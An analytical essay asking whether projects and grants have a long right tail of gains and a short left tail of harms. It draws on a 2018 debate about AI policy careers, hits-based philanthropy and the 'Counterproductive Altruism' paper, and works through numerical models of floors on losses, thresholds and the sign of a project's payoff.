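# Do projects have a long right tail of gains and a short left tail of losses?

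## The claim about project payoffs and where it came from

Charities, research groups, start-ups, political campaigns and government programmes differ enormously in how much effect they have. A project's payoff is the good it does minus its harms and costs, compared with what would have happened without it. Anyone who chooses which projects to join or fund relies on some idea of how many projects come to nothing, how much better the best are than the rest, and how bad the worst are.

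On one view, project payoffs have a long right tail and a short left tail. The right tail holds the rare, very good outcomes, and the left tail holds the rare, very bad ones. Someone who accepts this view has a reason to take long shots, because a failure wastes little more than the effort that went into it and a success can be very valuable. But if the left tail is also long, long shots can do serious damage.

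### A debate about careers in AI policy

A compact statement of the claim comes from a debate about careers. In 2018, at a community centre called the Berkeley REACH, Ben Pace and Richard Ngo publicly debated how valuable it is for people to go into AI policy and strategy, which is work on how governments and companies should handle artificial intelligence. Both were concerned about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its prospects. Ngo thought policy careers were a good way to reduce it, and Pace was doubtful. They used a format called "double crux", in which two people who disagree look for a claim that both their positions depend on, so that settling it would change somebody's mind. They came nowhere near finding one that day, but the discussion continued afterwards. In October 2018 Ngo published *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy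 work*, which sets out Pace's model of how people come to have a large impact and Ngo's objections to it.

This essay is weak support for a general theory. Pace edited the text and endorsed the wording of the cruxes as broadly accurate, but he did not consider it a perfect argument, or what he would have written given ten hours. He estimated that he had spent 20 to 30 hours in total thinking about policy as a career. Ngo warned that the essay was "intrinsically skewed" because it gave many more words to Ngo's own side. The claim about tails is therefore one item in a summary that an opponent wrote. Neither of them offered data for it, but it is explicit enough to be worth checking.

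Pace claimed that the impact small groups can have has become much more heavy-tailed since the industrial revolution, and that people should put significant effort into reorienting themselves towards high-variance strategies. Pace also claimed that AI policy is a poor place either to get big wins or to learn the mindset that leads to them.

A heavy tail is one in which extreme outcomes are common enough to dominate the average. Ngo uses wealth as an example, since most people are fairly close to the median and the richest are millions of times further from it. Height doesn't have a heavy tail, because no one is a hundred times as tall as the average person. A high-variance strategy is one of choosing projects whose outcomes are widely spread, whatever their average. Variance measures spread in both directions, so a strategy can have high variance because it sometimes succeeds wildly, because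 it sometimes fails terribly, or both.

Pace saw the difficulty and attached a condition to the second claim. High variance is worth seeking only if the tails are "long to the right and not to the left", and it seemed to him that they are. He reasoned that most projects never pull a useful lever and do nothing, while a few pull crucial levers and solve open problems or make it easier for people to coordinate. (A lever is a point in a system where a small effort produces a large, lasting change.) This reasoning covers projects that achieve nothing and projects that achieve a lot, but not the harmful projects that the condition is about.

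Ngo objected to the first claim on other grounds, arguing that success is a poor guide to impact, since someone else would often have produced much the same result. Ngo objected to the second by distinguishing high-impact goals from high-variance strategies. A start-up with a crazy business idea should probably not carry it out in crazy ways. It would do better to join the start-up programme Y Combinator, raise venture capital and follow the standard advice. Similarly, reducing existential risk may be an unusual goal that people can pursue by ordinary methods. This point has some force even if Pace is right about the tails. Perhaps the large gains come mostly from picking a neglected goal, in which case a person can achieve them without using a risky method.

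The two disagreed more on the third claim. Ngo called governments "very big levers" because of their scale and their power to coerce, and credited them with driving the eradication of smallpox and the development of the internet. Ngo also expected AI to cause political and economic shocks, after which governments would panic and turn to whichever advisers had ideas ready. Governments with that much power can presumably also do great harm, but Ngo's examples were all successes.

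### The objection from the comments

A reader addressed the missing half in the comments, writing that there were many examples of small groups of passionate people "changing the world for the worse", generally through consequences they had not foreseen but sometimes through ones they could have. The reader added that there were also "sleeping dragons that should not be awoken". The reader named communism as a left-tail policy and described existential risk as a sort of heavy left tail, while admitting that this stretched the notation.

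Ngo agreed in general that long left tails exist, and called revolutions a classic example, along with small, ideologically polarised groups that take extreme actions. Ngo more tentatively suggested environmental groups that blocked genetically engineered crops, scepticism about global warming, and "perhaps also OpenAI". OpenAI was then a non-profit AI laboratory less than three years old, and Ngo gave no reason for including it. Some years later, in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a page of brief notes, Ngo disclosed working at OpenAI. Historians can at least argue over what a finished revolution did, but nobody in 2018 could have quantified OpenAI's payoff, and even whether it would be positive or negative was disputable.

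Ngo did not accept the idea of sleeping dragons, because there seemed to be few cases in which a small group had created a technology that would not otherwise have appeared, or would have appeared in a safer form. The reply was that some inventions arrive well after they become feasible because nobody had thought of them, and that political action gives clearer cases. Without the Black Hand, the Serbian secret society linked to the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the First World War might not have happened, or might have taken a different form. If so, a tiny group caused enormous harm. Someone who thinks the European powers would have found another occasion for war will assign the Black Hand a much smaller payoff, just as Ngo does for the founders of Google.

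A further exchange, about poverty in Asia, also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Ngo had suggested that, if any small group deserved credit for the large fall in Asian poverty, it was governments and leaders such as Deng Xiaoping and Lee Kuan Yew. The objecting reader replied that these leaders had mainly undone bad policies rather than made good ones. If so, some of the gains in the right tail reversed earlier losses in the left tail. Deng's reforms still have a very large payoff compared with a China without them. But anyone who lists the reforms among the successes of small groups should also list the policies they undid, and whoever introduced those policies, among the failures.

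The reader's phrase about small groups seems to reverse a saying usually credited to the anthropologist Margaret Mead, that a small group of committed citizens can change the world. Others have replied to the saying in similar ways. *What Margaret Mead Left Out*, an essay on political organising, says that most small groups flail about and "barely make a scratch". It also quotes the historian Rutger Bregman, who in the BBC's Reith Lectures praised the small, stubborn groups that have changed history, but conceded that some, like the Bolsheviks, changed it for the worse. The essay includes projects that do nothing, great good and great harm, but we can't learn from a saying how common each is.

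Another comment gave a reason for seeking variance that does not depend on the shape of the tails. If all that matters is crossing a threshold, such as humanity surviving, people should take risks when they expect to fall short and avoid them when they expect to succeed. Perhaps Pace thought the situation was worse than Ngo did. A reply partly agreed, but pointed out that raising the chance of survival is good whatever the chance is now. The argument also applies only to goals with a threshold, and the two tails are still what count for someone who wants the highest average payoff.

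### Four claims in one

"Long to the right and not to the left" packs together at least four claims.

1. Most projects are null projects: they leave the outcome they aimed at about where it would have been anyway.
2. A few projects are hits, with a gain many times that of a typical success.
3. Few projects do more harm than good.
4. The harm has a floor, a limit below which a project's payoff cannot fall.

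Any of these can be true while the others are false. If most projects are null and the rest are modest successes, there are no hits and little reason to take long shots. If nine projects in ten are null, the tenth may be as likely to do harm as good, so the first claim doesn't support the third. Harm can be rare but unlimited in size, as with a type of project that almost always goes well but very occasionally starts a war, or common but tightly limited, as when many schemes waste a little of other people's time.

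A null project can still do harm, which is easy to miss when reading the first claim. The project fails to change the outcome it aimed at, but its payoff counts everything, including costs and side effects. A campaign might leave the law unchanged and still use up the goodwill that a better campaign needed. Observers who record only whether a project met its goal would count that campaign as having no effect.

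The fourth claim is useful only if it puts a number on the worst possible loss. In a sense every project's losses are limited, because no project can do more damage than destroying everything of value, but that limit is too large to be reassuring. Pace's advice depends on the worst loss being small compared with the gains from the hits.

The exchange produced three positions. Pace argued that the right tail is long and the left tail is short, so people should favour high-variance projects. The objecting reader argued that the left tail is long too, so high-variance projects bring disasters as well as triumphs. Ngo argued that the right tail of impact is shorter than the right tail of success because of replacement, the extent to which someone else would have produced the same result without the project. The second and third positions are compatible, and Ngo more or less held both, but there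 is a slight tension between them because replacement shrinks harms as well as gains. Ngo's doubt about sleeping dragons is the replacement argument applied to the left tail.

### Ten invented projects

To see how the terms fit together, suppose that ten projects each cost 1 unit. Six are null and have no side effects, so each has a payoff of −1. Two are ordinary successes with a payoff of 4 each. One is a hit, with a payoff of 100. One goes wrong and has a payoff of −10. The table compares this case with two variations. In the first, the harmful project does far more damage. In the second, the six null projects each do 3 units of harm to bystanders on top of their cost.

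| | Original set | Rare, large harm | Common, small harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six projects that miss their aim | −1 each | −1 each | −4 each |
| Two ordinary successes | 4 each | 4 each | 4 each |
| One hit | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One project that goes wrong | −10 | −200 | −10 |
| Projects that harm others | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 7 in 10 |
| Average payoff | 9.2 | −9.8 | 7.4 |

In the original set, the typical project loses its costs, but the average project does very well, almost entirely because of the hit. Without it, the other nine average about −0.9. The tail dominates the average in this column, and Pace's picture looks much the same.

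The other two columns separate how often harm happens from how large it is. With rare, large harm, the same number of projects go wrong as before, but the ten together do more harm than good. With common, small harm, seven of the ten projects hurt somebody, but this lowers the average payoff only slightly. A survey that counted harmful projects would rank the second case as worse, even though the first does more harm overall. A survey that measured only the worst case would miss how widespread the harm is in the last column. A claim that the left tail is short therefore needs evidence on both the frequency and the size of harm.

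Evidence on size is harder to get. The worst payoff among the ten projects in the original set is −10, but other projects could have done worse. If one project in a thousand did 20,000 units of harm, the average would fall by 20 units, enough to turn a gain of 9.2 into a loss of about 11. A sample of ten projects would include no such disaster 99 times out of 100, and a sample of a thousand would still include none more than a third of the time.

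## The case for a long right tail and a short left tail

If the right tail is long and the left tail is short, a wider spread of outcomes raises the average payoff, because it adds large gains and hardly any losses. Pace only sketched this argument in 2018, but others had already worked out much of it.

### Why the best projects might be so much better

In the talk *Prospecting for Gold*, Cotton-Barratt (2016) of Oxford University compared opportunities to do good with gold in the ground. Most places have almost none and a few have a big seam. With solar power, by contrast, some places are sunnier than others, but the total power produced depends mainly on how many panels people put up. With gold, finding the seams matters more than covering a lot of ground. Trying things at random and keeping what works won't reliably find them, because five random holes will probably turn up nothing.

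Cotton-Barratt's evidence included a chart of the cost-effectiveness of health programmes in developing countries, using estimates from the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities*, a large survey of such programmes. Each column held programmes about ten times as cost-effective as those in the column to its left, and programmes in the last column were about 10,000 times as cost-effective as those in the first. Errors must account for some of that range, since a programme can reach the top of such a chart because somebody overestimated it, but they would have to be huge to account for all of it.

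There is also a theoretical reason to expect a long right tail. Cotton-Barratt argued that the value of a piece of work is roughly the product of three factors: how much good there is to do in the area, how effective the method is, and how well the team carries it out. Multiplying them turns modest differences in each factor into very large differences in value. Suppose each factor is independently either 1 or 10, with equal probability. One project in eight then scores 10 on all three, for a value of 1,000 against an average of about 166, and these projects provide three quarters of the total value. If the factors were added instead, the best projects would have a value of 30 against an average of 16.5.

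All of this concerns the right tail. A place can't hold less than no gold, and a chart with a logarithmic scale can't show the negative effect of a health programme that makes people sicker. Multiplying the three factors gives no left tail only because all three are positive. If a project's aim is mistaken, an effective method and an excellent team make the damage larger. Cotton-Barratt did discuss harm, comparing some technologies to dynamite, which gets gold out quickly but permanently destroys some of it. However, that comparison was part of an argument about which technologies people should develop first, and the talk's picture of the distribution doesn't include such harm.

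Cotton-Barratt was confident that opportunities have a heavy tail but unsure how far it extends, partly because people use up the best ones. Mass vaccination had probably been the best buy in global health 15 or 20 years earlier, but then the Gates Foundation paid for much of it, and the best remaining option was less cost-effective. Ordinary markets use up good opportunities efficiently, because people who lose money stop and copy those who are doing well, which drives down returns. Cotton-Barratt doubted that anything so efficient happens among altruists, but hoped that the tail would get thinner as more people looked for good opportunities. The right tail of past projects may therefore be longer than that of the projects available today.

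### How a floor rewards spread

Suppose a project's payoff follows a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of s. Doubling s doubles every gain and every loss. The gains and losses still cancel, so the average stays at 0 however large s becomes, and a person who wants the highest average has no reason to care about s.

Now suppose there is a floor at 0, so every loss becomes a 0. Half of the outcomes are still gains, and they average about 0.8s, so the average over all outcomes is about 0.4s (exactly s divided by the square root of 2π). Doubling the spread now doubles the average payoff.

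A floor at 0 is too generous, because a failed project has at least used up its costs. Put the floor at −c instead, where c is the largest possible loss. Then

average payoff = s × φ(c/s) − c × Φ(−c/s)

where φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from that curve comes out below x. To get this formula, split the outcomes at the floor. Those that would have fallen below it have a total probability of Φ(−c/s), and each now counts as −c, which gives the second term. Those above it contribute s × φ(c/s). When c is 0 the formula gives 0.4s again, and when c is very large both terms shrink towards 0, as if there were no floor. In between, the average always rises with s, at a rate of φ(c/s).

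How fast it rises depends on how far away the floor is. The table shows the average payoff for several spreads and floors.

| Spread | No floor | Floor at 0 | Floor at −1 | Floor at −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.99 | 1.53 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.99 | 3.51 | 0.83 |

A floor at −10 adds almost nothing for a project with a spread of 1 or 2, which almost never falls that far. Even at a spread of 10, it adds less than a quarter of what a floor at −1 adds. So a limit on losses helps much only if the largest possible loss is small compared with the spread.

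A close floor can also give a project a positive average when it would have a negative one without the floor. If the average before the floor is μ instead of 0, the average after it is μ plus the formula's value with c + μ in place of c. For example, a project with an average of −1 and a floor at −1 has an average of −1 + 0.4s after the floor, which is positive once the spread s exceeds about 2.5.

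The normal distribution has thin tails, so it understates Pace's case. A lognormal distribution is probably closer to what Pace and Cotton-Barratt had in mind. A lognormal quantity is roughly the product of many independent positive factors. Its logarithm follows a bell curve, and it never falls below 0. If m is the median and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, the average is m × exp(σ²/2). With a median of 1, the average is 1.6 when σ is 1, 7.4 when σ is 2, and 90 when σ is 3. Raising σ moves the good outcomes far to the right, but the bad ones can only move closer to 0.

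When σ is 3, the top 1% of projects provide about three quarters of the total. A project at the 90th percentile returns about 47, which is about half the average. This is why Cotton-Barratt thought someone could reasonably be disappointed to learn that an opportunity ranks there.

Bad results may also be harmless when a group needs only one good result. In *The virtue of high variance approaches*, the blogger MacIver (2014) considered several people working independently on the same task, such as inventing something that everyone can copy once it exists. If results are normally distributed and at least four people try, raising everyone's standard deviation improves the expected best result more than raising everyone's average by the same amount, because the best of four attempts is on average slightly more than one standard deviation above the mean. If the results add together, as when each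 person treats different patients, only the average matters.

A follow-up, MacIver's *Relaxing some assumptions from the "high variance strategies" post*, gives a case where this advice fails. Suppose every attempt lands exactly one spread above or below the average. However many people try, the best result can't be more than one spread above the average, so extra spread never beats an equal increase in the average. The advice therefore works only if the right tail reaches far enough and people can discard the failures. *Math intuitions on variance* illustrates the second requirement with film-making. If half of all takes are bad and a director shoots ten, the chance that all ten are bad is about 0.1%, but relying on this makes sense only "if there is no cost to bad takes". A director can leave bad takes out of the film, but abandoning a project that has injured people doesn't undo the injuries.

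### Hits-based giving

Some large funders choose projects in much this way. In a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, Holden Karnofsky called the approach hits-based giving. He suspected that philanthropy is a "hits business", in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures, and he was open to funding work with a more than 90% chance of failing. Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and its *Hits-Based Giving* is an updated statement of the approach.

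Both versions use the same example. One grant of $1 million would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. Another has a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Each prevents 500 deaths on average, so the funder regards them as equally promising. The example assumes that the worst outcome is a wasted grant.

Karnofsky gave three reasons for expecting the long shots to be better in practice. The first was that a few risky grants in the past seem to have had enormous effects. The second was that philanthropists don't have to make a profit or persuade voters, so they can support unproven ideas and wait decades for results. The third was an analogy with venture capital, where a few investments earn most of the returns. Coefficient Giving adds a fourth reason: other funders have probably already supported the ideas with strong evidence, expert agreement and obvious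 appeal.

Karnofsky and Coefficient Giving cite impressive historical examples, two of which they share. The Rockefeller Foundation invested in agricultural research that helped start the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving about a billion lives. Katharine McCormick paid for the early research behind the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky's third example is the long effort by conservative donors to change the American legal profession, while Coefficient Giving instead cites the March of Dimes and Jonas Salk's polio vaccine.

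The 2016 examples do much less to show that the left tail is short. Karnofsky noted that they illustrate the size of the effects, whatever their direction, and a liberal and a conservative could easily disagree about whether the legal movement belongs in the right tail or the left. Karnofsky also admitted possible survivorship bias, since people remember the grants that worked, but replied that each donor would have been on a short list of prominent philanthropists interested in the issue. If so, the successes didn't come from a vast pool of forgotten failures. This is a fair reply about projects that had no effect, but it leaves open how many of the other donors on those short lists did harm. Karnofsky's conclusion that one such hit plus many failures would make a very good portfolio is right if the failures lose only the money spent on them.

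Hits-based giving also means dropping some ordinary precautions. Karnofsky did not require strong evidence, a high chance of success or agreement among experts, and did not try hard to avoid controversy, because he thought any rule that would have excluded the greatest hits of the past must be a bad rule for finding new ones. But the same rules presumably exclude some harmful projects too, so a funder who drops them needs other safeguards. The essay proposed deep knowledge of the field, an active search for counterarguments, and a refusal to deceive or coerce people. Karnofsky thought people had done a great deal of harm when they were so convinced of their unusual ideas that they ignored common-sense ethics.

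Another safeguard is to consider the best and worst plausible cases. In the 2016 essay, the worst case indicated how cautiously to proceed and how much work to put into counterarguments. Coefficient Giving now goes further and aims for projects "where the worst case is acceptable". It also accepts that nearly all ambitious grants have some chance of a negative outcome, such as a badly run advocacy campaign setting back the policy it was meant to promote.

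Hits-based giving rests on a more modest claim than Pace's. Pace thought that projects in general have a short left tail. A hits-based funder only needs to find projects that do and turn down the rest. This narrower claim is easier to defend, but the approach works only if the funder can foresee each project's worst case.

Coefficient Giving reports hits of its own. In 2017 it began large-scale funding for David Baker's protein design laboratory, and Baker shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. Campaign groups it supported won promises from more than 2,700 companies to stop using eggs from caged hens. It also lists failures: research on gene drives to fight malaria that has not yet saved lives, advocacy for pandemic preparedness that produced little of the proposed spending, and scientific projects that were never finished or did not advance their field. The list includes no grant that made things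 worse, which fits the idea of a short left tail. But the funder chose the list, and it may have left out harmful grants because they are more embarrassing than null ones and often harder to recognise.

### Adding a rare disaster

A project's expected value can depend heavily on its worst case. A hypothetical project costs 1 unit and usually returns nothing, but has a 9% chance of returning 5 and a 1% chance of returning 200, so its expected net gain is 1.45 units. If one percentage point of probability moves from a return of 0 to a return of −200, the project has an expected net loss of 0.55 units.

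| Return | Probability with a floor | Probability with a rare disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 9% | 9% |
| 0 | 90% | 89% |
| −200 | 0% | 1% |
| Average return | 2.45 | 0.45 |
| Average payoff, after the cost of 1 | **1.45** | **−0.55** |

In the first version the worst payoff is −1, and the project is an excellent bet although it fails nine times in ten. The second version adds a possible disaster, which makes the project a bad bet. The chance of success is 10% in both, so someone who watched a handful of such projects would probably see no difference. The possible disaster also roughly doubles the variance, so someone who looked for high variance alone would pick the worse project.

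With a loss of 200, the average stays above 0 only if the chance of disaster is below about 0.7%, or one in 138. A funder who considers only "plausible" worst cases could easily leave out a disaster that unlikely. If the chance stays at 1%, the project breaks even when the disaster costs 145, so a limit on losses below that amount would make the bet worthwhile, but the funder would have to know that the limit existed.

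Losses are more clearly limited in some kinds of work than in others. In *When the downside is limited and the upside is not*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, simon argued that donors should welcome variance when the possible losses are small and bounded and the possible gains are very high. That makes it easier to support uncertain global health programmes, which may not work but are unlikely to hurt anyone. simon was more hesitant about AI safety research, which might lead to more dangerous AI, and about political lobbying, which could backfire on the organisations involved. These are rough judgements without data, but if they are right, the argument is weakest in AI policy, the field that Pace and Ngo were debating.

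### Choosing long shots without liking risk

The argument for choosing long shots doesn't require any taste for risk. A risk-neutral person ranks options by their average payoff alone. A risk-loving person will accept a lower average to get more spread, while a risk-averse person will do so to get less.

The grants in the hits-based example show how these attitudes differ. A risk-neutral funder is indifferent between preventing 500 deaths for certain and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. If the long shot would prevent only 4,800 deaths, its average falls to 480 and the risk-neutral funder chooses the certain grant, though a risk-loving funder may still prefer the long shot. If the long shot would prevent 5,200, its average is 520, and the risk-neutral funder chooses it despite a 90% chance of preventing no deaths.

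Pace's argument requires only that a person be risk-neutral. When a nearby floor limits losses, more spread in outcomes raises the average, which is what a risk-neutral person wants. Without the floor, outcomes are symmetrical, and more spread appeals only to a risk-loving person. That person might also accept the project with the rare disaster, which a risk-neutral person would refuse. Karnofsky described the funder as "unusually agnostic" about whether big risks are better than proven work, and Coefficient Giving also says it has no inherent preference for either.

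A risk-neutral funder may still have a reason to lean towards safer projects. Coefficient Giving suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic. This matters most for long shots, whose value depends on small probabilities that nobody can measure well. In the invented project with a floor, if the true chance of the 200-unit return is 0.25% rather than 1%, the average payoff drops from 1.45 to −0.05. Few people could tell those two probabilities apart before the project began, so a mistake about the right tail can make the average payoff negative even when the left tail is as short as Pace thought.

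### Taking risks to reach a target

The threshold argument from the comments on the 2018 debate gives variance a value even when the two tails are the same length. Some goals are all or nothing. A candidate needs enough votes to win, and losing by a little is no better than losing by a lot. If the result follows a normal distribution with average μ and spread s, the chance of reaching a target t is

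P(success) = Φ((μ − t)/s)

Increasing s moves this chance towards 50%, raising it when the expected result is below the target and lowering it when the expected result is above the target.

A candidate who expects 46% of the vote and needs 50% has a 2.3% chance of winning if the spread is 2 percentage points. A riskier campaign with the same expected vote raises that chance to 16% if the spread is 4 points, and to 31% if it is 8. An opponent who expects 54% should take less risk, because the same increases in spread cut the chance of winning from 98% to 84% and then to 69%. The vote outcomes are symmetrical, but their value to the candidates isn't, because a candidate who falls far short of 50% loses no more than one who just misses it.

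MacIver (2014) showed in *Another take on high variance strategies* that if the target is more than one spread (standard deviation) above the expected result, a small increase in spread helps more than an equal increase in the average. A candidate who expects 46% of the vote, with a spread of 2 points, is two spreads short of the 50% needed to win. Raising the expected vote by one point increases the chance of winning from 2.3% to 6.7%, while raising the spread by one point increases it to 9.1%. A candidate who expects 49%, with the same spread, is only half a spread short and gains more from raising the average.

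A simulation in *When high variance strategies win* (2016) shows the same pattern in a game where the highest score wins. The weaker strategy's chance of winning starts at 20% and climbs towards 50% as its variance increases. The author kept losing to a high-variance strategy, "the Hare", but had the higher total score over many games because the Hare's average was slightly lower. Which strategy was better depends on whether the players were trying to win games or collect points.

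For most projects, the payoff depends more on how much they achieve than on whether they reach a threshold. Giving another thousand people clean water is valuable whether or not a programme reaches its target. Even when there is a real threshold, one small project may barely change the odds of reaching it. Suppose everything else affecting a goal has an average of 0 and a spread of 10, and success requires 20. The chance of success is 2.28%. Adding an independent project with an average of 0 and a spread of 1 raises it to 2.33%, and so does adding a project that reliably contributes 0.1. The threshold argument is much stronger for a project that might close the gap by itself.

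In the 2018 comments the target was human survival, and the reply was that a higher chance of survival is always better. If so, only each project's average effect on the probability of catastrophe matters. But according to the same reply, the current level of risk would still matter if each halving of the risk were equally difficult, so that going from 32% to 16% took as much work as going from 16% to 8%. An attempt to get from 32% to 16% might then accidentally push the risk up to 64%.

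Suppose that a project has an even chance of halving the risk of catastrophe or doubling it. If the risk starts at 32%, it becomes either 16% or 64%, an average of 40%, so the project makes things worse. If it starts at 80%, it becomes either 40% or 100%, an average of 70%, so the project helps. A risk of 80% can't double because probability stops at 100%, which limits how much harm the project can do. The project lowers the average risk whenever the starting risk is above two thirds. An optimist and a pessimist could therefore agree about the project's possible effects and still disagree about whether to attempt it, because they have different estimates of the current risk.

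It is hard to tell whether Pace and Ngo disagreed for this reason. Ngo thought researchers would probably find a technical solution to AI safety, but put the chance that people would then oversee it carefully at "maybe 50-50". Pace thought a solution was unlikely, but that people would probably implement it well if they found one. Neither estimated the total risk, and their views could easily imply similar estimates.

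## The case that the left tail is long too

Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020) argue in *Counterproductive Altruism* that the long right tail of gains has a counterpart on the left. They were writing about effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to look for the ways of doing the most good. They argue that much of its appeal depends on the Heavy Tail Hypothesis, their name for the idea that the best causes and charities do orders of magnitude more good than average ones, and so account for a large part of the total. They then ask whether harm follows the same pattern, with the worst projects doing orders of magnitude more damage than useless or slightly harmful ones. If it does, a donor can't assume that a failed grant will at worst waste only the money, or that the probability of a harm shrinks very quickly as the harm gets larger.

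### Turning the usual arguments around

People who believe the right tail is long usually cite extreme successes, systematic comparisons of programmes, and the lack of an efficient market in good deeds. Kokotajlo and Oprea think each of these is also a reason to expect a long left tail.

Extreme failures are about as easy to find as extreme successes. Smallpox eradication saved many millions of lives, and the Great Leap Forward, which Mao Zedong's government meant to make China rich, led to a famine that killed tens of millions. These examples prove that government-scale projects can end in either extreme, but they give little evidence of how often projects do. A donor choosing between two charities may also reasonably doubt that the Great Leap Forward belongs in the same distribution as the charities' projects.

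The argument from systematic studies is harder to apply to the left tail. Cost-effectiveness charts like Cotton-Barratt's show enormous variation among health programmes, but they mostly include programmes that somebody already considers beneficial. The absence of disasters from these charts is therefore poor evidence that the left tail is short. To show that it is long, researchers would still have to measure harm directly, as some trials do.

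The argument about markets carries over best to losses. A company that sells a useless product usually loses its customers, but a charity gets its money from donors, who may live thousands of miles from the people it affects and never hear how things turned out. This helps explain why excellent opportunities can go unused for years, and it explains equally well why harmful projects can continue for years. Journalists, courts and voters do sometimes stop bad projects, and they are more likely to notice a catastrophe than a slight waste, but they may notice it very late.

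### Crowding out

Kokotajlo and Oprea's first new argument is that a person who takes on an ambitious goal may keep someone better from taking it on. If the first person fails where the other would have succeeded, the loss is as large as the success would have been.

Suppose a goal is worth 100 units. A new team has a 20% chance of achieving it, but if the new team starts, another team that would have had a 10% chance won't try. If the two chances are independent, the new team makes a difference of +100 in 18% of cases, when it succeeds and the other would have failed. It makes a difference of −100 in 8% of cases, when it fails and the other would have succeeded. In the remaining 74%, the result is the same. The average is a gain of 10. If the two teams' chances were swapped, the average would be a loss of 10.

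So crowding out produces a left tail, and the possible loss is large for any goal worth attempting. But this tail has limits that could reassure Pace. The loss never exceeds the value of the goal, and it is rarer than the gain as long as the new team is more likely to succeed than the one it displaces. It is rarer still if the other team might have carried on anyway. If the new team deters the other only a quarter of the time, the chance of losing 100 drops to 2% and the average outcome rises to 16.

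These losses are also nearly invisible. When a team tries something and fails, an outsider records a null project because they can't see the success that would have happened instead.

### Multiplied factors and ignorance

The second new argument is that estimating a project's effect means multiplying many independent quantities, even for a narrow type of project such as handing out bed nets against malaria. Kokotajlo and Oprea conclude that the distribution of charitable projects' effectiveness should have a tail at least as heavy as a lognormal distribution's.

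This is incomplete as an argument for a left tail, because an effect can be harmful only if at least one factor can be negative. Cotton-Barratt's three factors were all positive, so they gave only a right tail.

Such factors aren't hard to find. An advocacy campaign's effect might be the number of people it reaches, times the share it persuades, times the value of the policy it promotes. If the policy is a mistake, the last factor is negative.

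A project can also lose value because its payoff is its benefits minus its harms. Planting trees cools the climate by taking carbon dioxide out of the air, and warms it by covering bright snow with dark leaves. The cooling is usually larger, but in some snowy places the warming is larger. Suppose that a project's benefits and harms are independent and lognormal, and that the median harm is a tenth of the median benefit. If the natural logarithm of each has a standard deviation of 1, the harm exceeds the benefit about 5% of the time. If the standard deviation is 2, that happens about 21% of the time, even though the average payoff rises from 1.5 to 6.7 times the median benefit. Wider variation in the size of effects therefore makes net harm more common when projects can do harm.

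Their third new argument concerns the burden of proof. Someone who hasn't studied a set of projects can't say within several orders of magnitude how effective each one is, so for that person the projects' possible effects span a huge range. The default assumption should therefore be heavy tails, and anyone who thinks a tail is short needs to give a reason.

That seems right as advice about where to start, because people have to act on the uncertainty they have. But it describes what the observer knows more than it describes the projects. A little research can often supply the missing reason. A badly run library, for example, might waste its whole budget but is very unlikely to kill anybody. People can also be unsure of the size of an effect but confident of its direction. They may have no idea whether a vaccine programme will save a hundred lives or a hundred thousand, and still be nearly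 certain that it will save some.

### Sign and magnitude

The direction and the size of a payoff are easier to think about separately. Write a project's payoff as

payoff = S × M

where M is its magnitude, which is always positive, and S is its sign, either +1 or −1. Let p be the probability that S is +1. Suppose for now that harms and gains have the same distribution of magnitudes, with an average of A. Gains contribute p × A to the average payoff and harms take away (1 − p) × A, so

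average payoff = (2p − 1) × A

The left tail here is exactly as long as the right, but the average is positive whenever a gain is more likely than a harm. The table uses lognormal magnitudes with a median of 1, and σ is the standard deviation of their logarithm.

| Chance of a gain | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.3 | 5.9 | 72 |
| 60% | 0.3 | 1.5 | 18 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | −0.3 | −1.5 | −18 |

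A long left tail alone therefore doesn't make ambitious projects a bad choice. Someone who is right about the direction 60% of the time still does better, on average, by choosing projects with a wide range of magnitudes. For someone who is right only 40% of the time, the same advice is bad, because a wider range multiplies the average loss just as it would have multiplied an average gain. Whether seeking variance is wise thus depends on the direction, which hardly matters under Pace's floor.

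Harms and gains needn't be the same size. If a project has probability p of being beneficial, and gains average G and harms average H, the average payoff is p × G − (1 − p) × H, which is zero when p = H/(G + H). If harms are three times as large as gains, a project needs more than a 75% chance of being beneficial for its average payoff to be positive. That threshold rises to about 91% if harms are ten times as large as gains, and falls to about 9% if they are a tenth as large. The last case is close to what Pace had in mind.

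It would be more worrying if the sign were hardest to predict for the largest projects. Suppose that σ is 3, so that the top 1% of projects again account for about three quarters of the total magnitude, and that only 30% of those projects are beneficial, compared with 90% of the rest. More than 89% of all projects then do good, but the average payoff is about −9, because the smaller projects contribute +18 and the largest ones contribute −27. Someone who sampled a few dozen of these projects would probably see none of the largest ones and conclude that the average payoff is positive.

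Kokotajlo and Oprea reach the same conclusion without the arithmetic. A class of projects can do more harm than good even if almost every project in it is beneficial, and they suggest that this could be true of foreign aid, food aid or billionaires' philanthropy. Their conclusion contradicts an earlier claim by the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, that the value of a class is roughly the value of its best member. That approximation works if the distribution has only a right tail.

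They also conclude that stopping someone from launching a project in the far left tail is itself an opportunity in the far right tail. Sometimes a person can do the most good by holding back a project of their own. This gives some support to critics who say that effective altruists neglect institutions, since large institutions have the power to do the largest harms. But people who try to stop projects, like those who launch them, have to predict whether a project will do good or harm. Blocking a project reverses its payoff, so mistakenly blocking a very good project is as bad as launching an equally harmful one.

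Modest skill at predicting signs is worth a lot. Take the case where σ is 3 and 60% of projects are beneficial. Funding all of them gives 18 units for each project considered. Now suppose a reviewer judges the direction correctly 70% of the time, whether the project is good or bad, and the funder backs only those that pass. Of every 100 projects, 42 good ones and 12 bad ones get through, and the average for each project considered rises to 27, although nearly half the projects get nothing. (The problem gets worse when many groups judge separately and any one of them can go ahead, which is known as the unilateralist's curse.)

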